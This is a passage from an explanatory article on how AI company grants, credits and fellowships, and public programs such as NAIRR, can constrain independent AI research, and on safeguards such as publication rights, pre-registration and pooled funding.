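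The funding also ties researchers to Anthropic in smaller ways. Anthropic's official rules for its science credits let the company use winners' names and photographs in its advertising forever, without payment. In the fellowship, Anthropic's staff propose the projects, and over 35% of past fellows went on to work at the company. This doesn't prove that the research is biased, but it gives a fellow who hopes for a job there a reason to avoid questions that could embarrass the company.

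Public programs can still involve the company whose model is being tested. NAIRR's committee that matches projects with resources includes a representative of every provider, according to Dahan and colleagues, and the providers listed in January 2026 included Anthropic and OpenAI. A researcher who wants free access to OpenAI's models to look for faults in them may therefore have to show OpenAI the plan first. Applicants who ask only for government computers can keep their proposals hidden from the companies, but those computers can't run the companies' models.

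### Safeguards, and the argument for taking the money

The simplest safeguard is a contract that lets the researchers publish whatever they find. If they do publish, q in the formula rises to 1. Paskov and colleagues report that one expert they interviewed recommended such contracts, but they note that a team is less likely to get one if it badly needs the company. Teams with little bargaining power do better when the same terms apply to every applicant. Anthropic promises that its wellbeing grantees will work "fully independently", and Vota reports that Anthropic won't veto or delay their findings and that they must disclose its funding.

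Companies decide which studies their grants fund, even when researchers have the right to publish the results. Anthropic will select perhaps three to ten teams for its wellbeing grants, and a team with an awkward question might be left out. OpenAI's own panel of researchers and experts picked the winners of its mental health grants.

Pre-registration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis before they collect data, makes it harder to change the analysis to suit a funder. It also leaves a public record of studies that never report a result, so readers can estimate what is missing. In the post for METR, Righetti also recommends registering forecasts, which cost little compared with a trial. Without the forecasts for the biology trial, a company could have called the trial's null result obvious, and a critic could have called it meaningless.

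Companies can fund researchers through an intermediary. If five companies contribute equally to a fund, each can withdraw only a fifth of the money when it dislikes a result. But all five may prefer reassuring findings about AI in general, so pooling money protects research better from one company's wishes than from the whole industry's. The biology trial was further protected because it also took money from funders outside the industry and gave no funder authority over the design.

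Those who accept company support reply that many studies would otherwise never happen. The NSF makes a similar argument for NAIRR, crediting its private partners with enabling work that might have been "difficult or impossible" without them. OpenAI especially encourages applicants with little money. Flawed funding may be better than none, especially for a junior researcher who can't get a grant.

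The strength of this reply depends on what the company provides. In the 750-person example, the model calls cost $800, which a university could pay itself, so the credits are a poor reason to accept any condition on publication. The reply is stronger for agent benchmarks, where model calls can be nearly the whole bill and a group without credits might have to give up.

It is strongest where only the developer can supply what the researchers need, such as an unreleased model or, as in the biology trial, one without its safety filters. Anthropic's credit programs exclude unreleased models, which it reserves for a very limited number of testing partners. Anthropic names the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and METR among its outside testers. A university group that isn't on such a list can't buy access, so even if it raised all the money for participants and staff independently,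 it would still need the developer's permission to begin.
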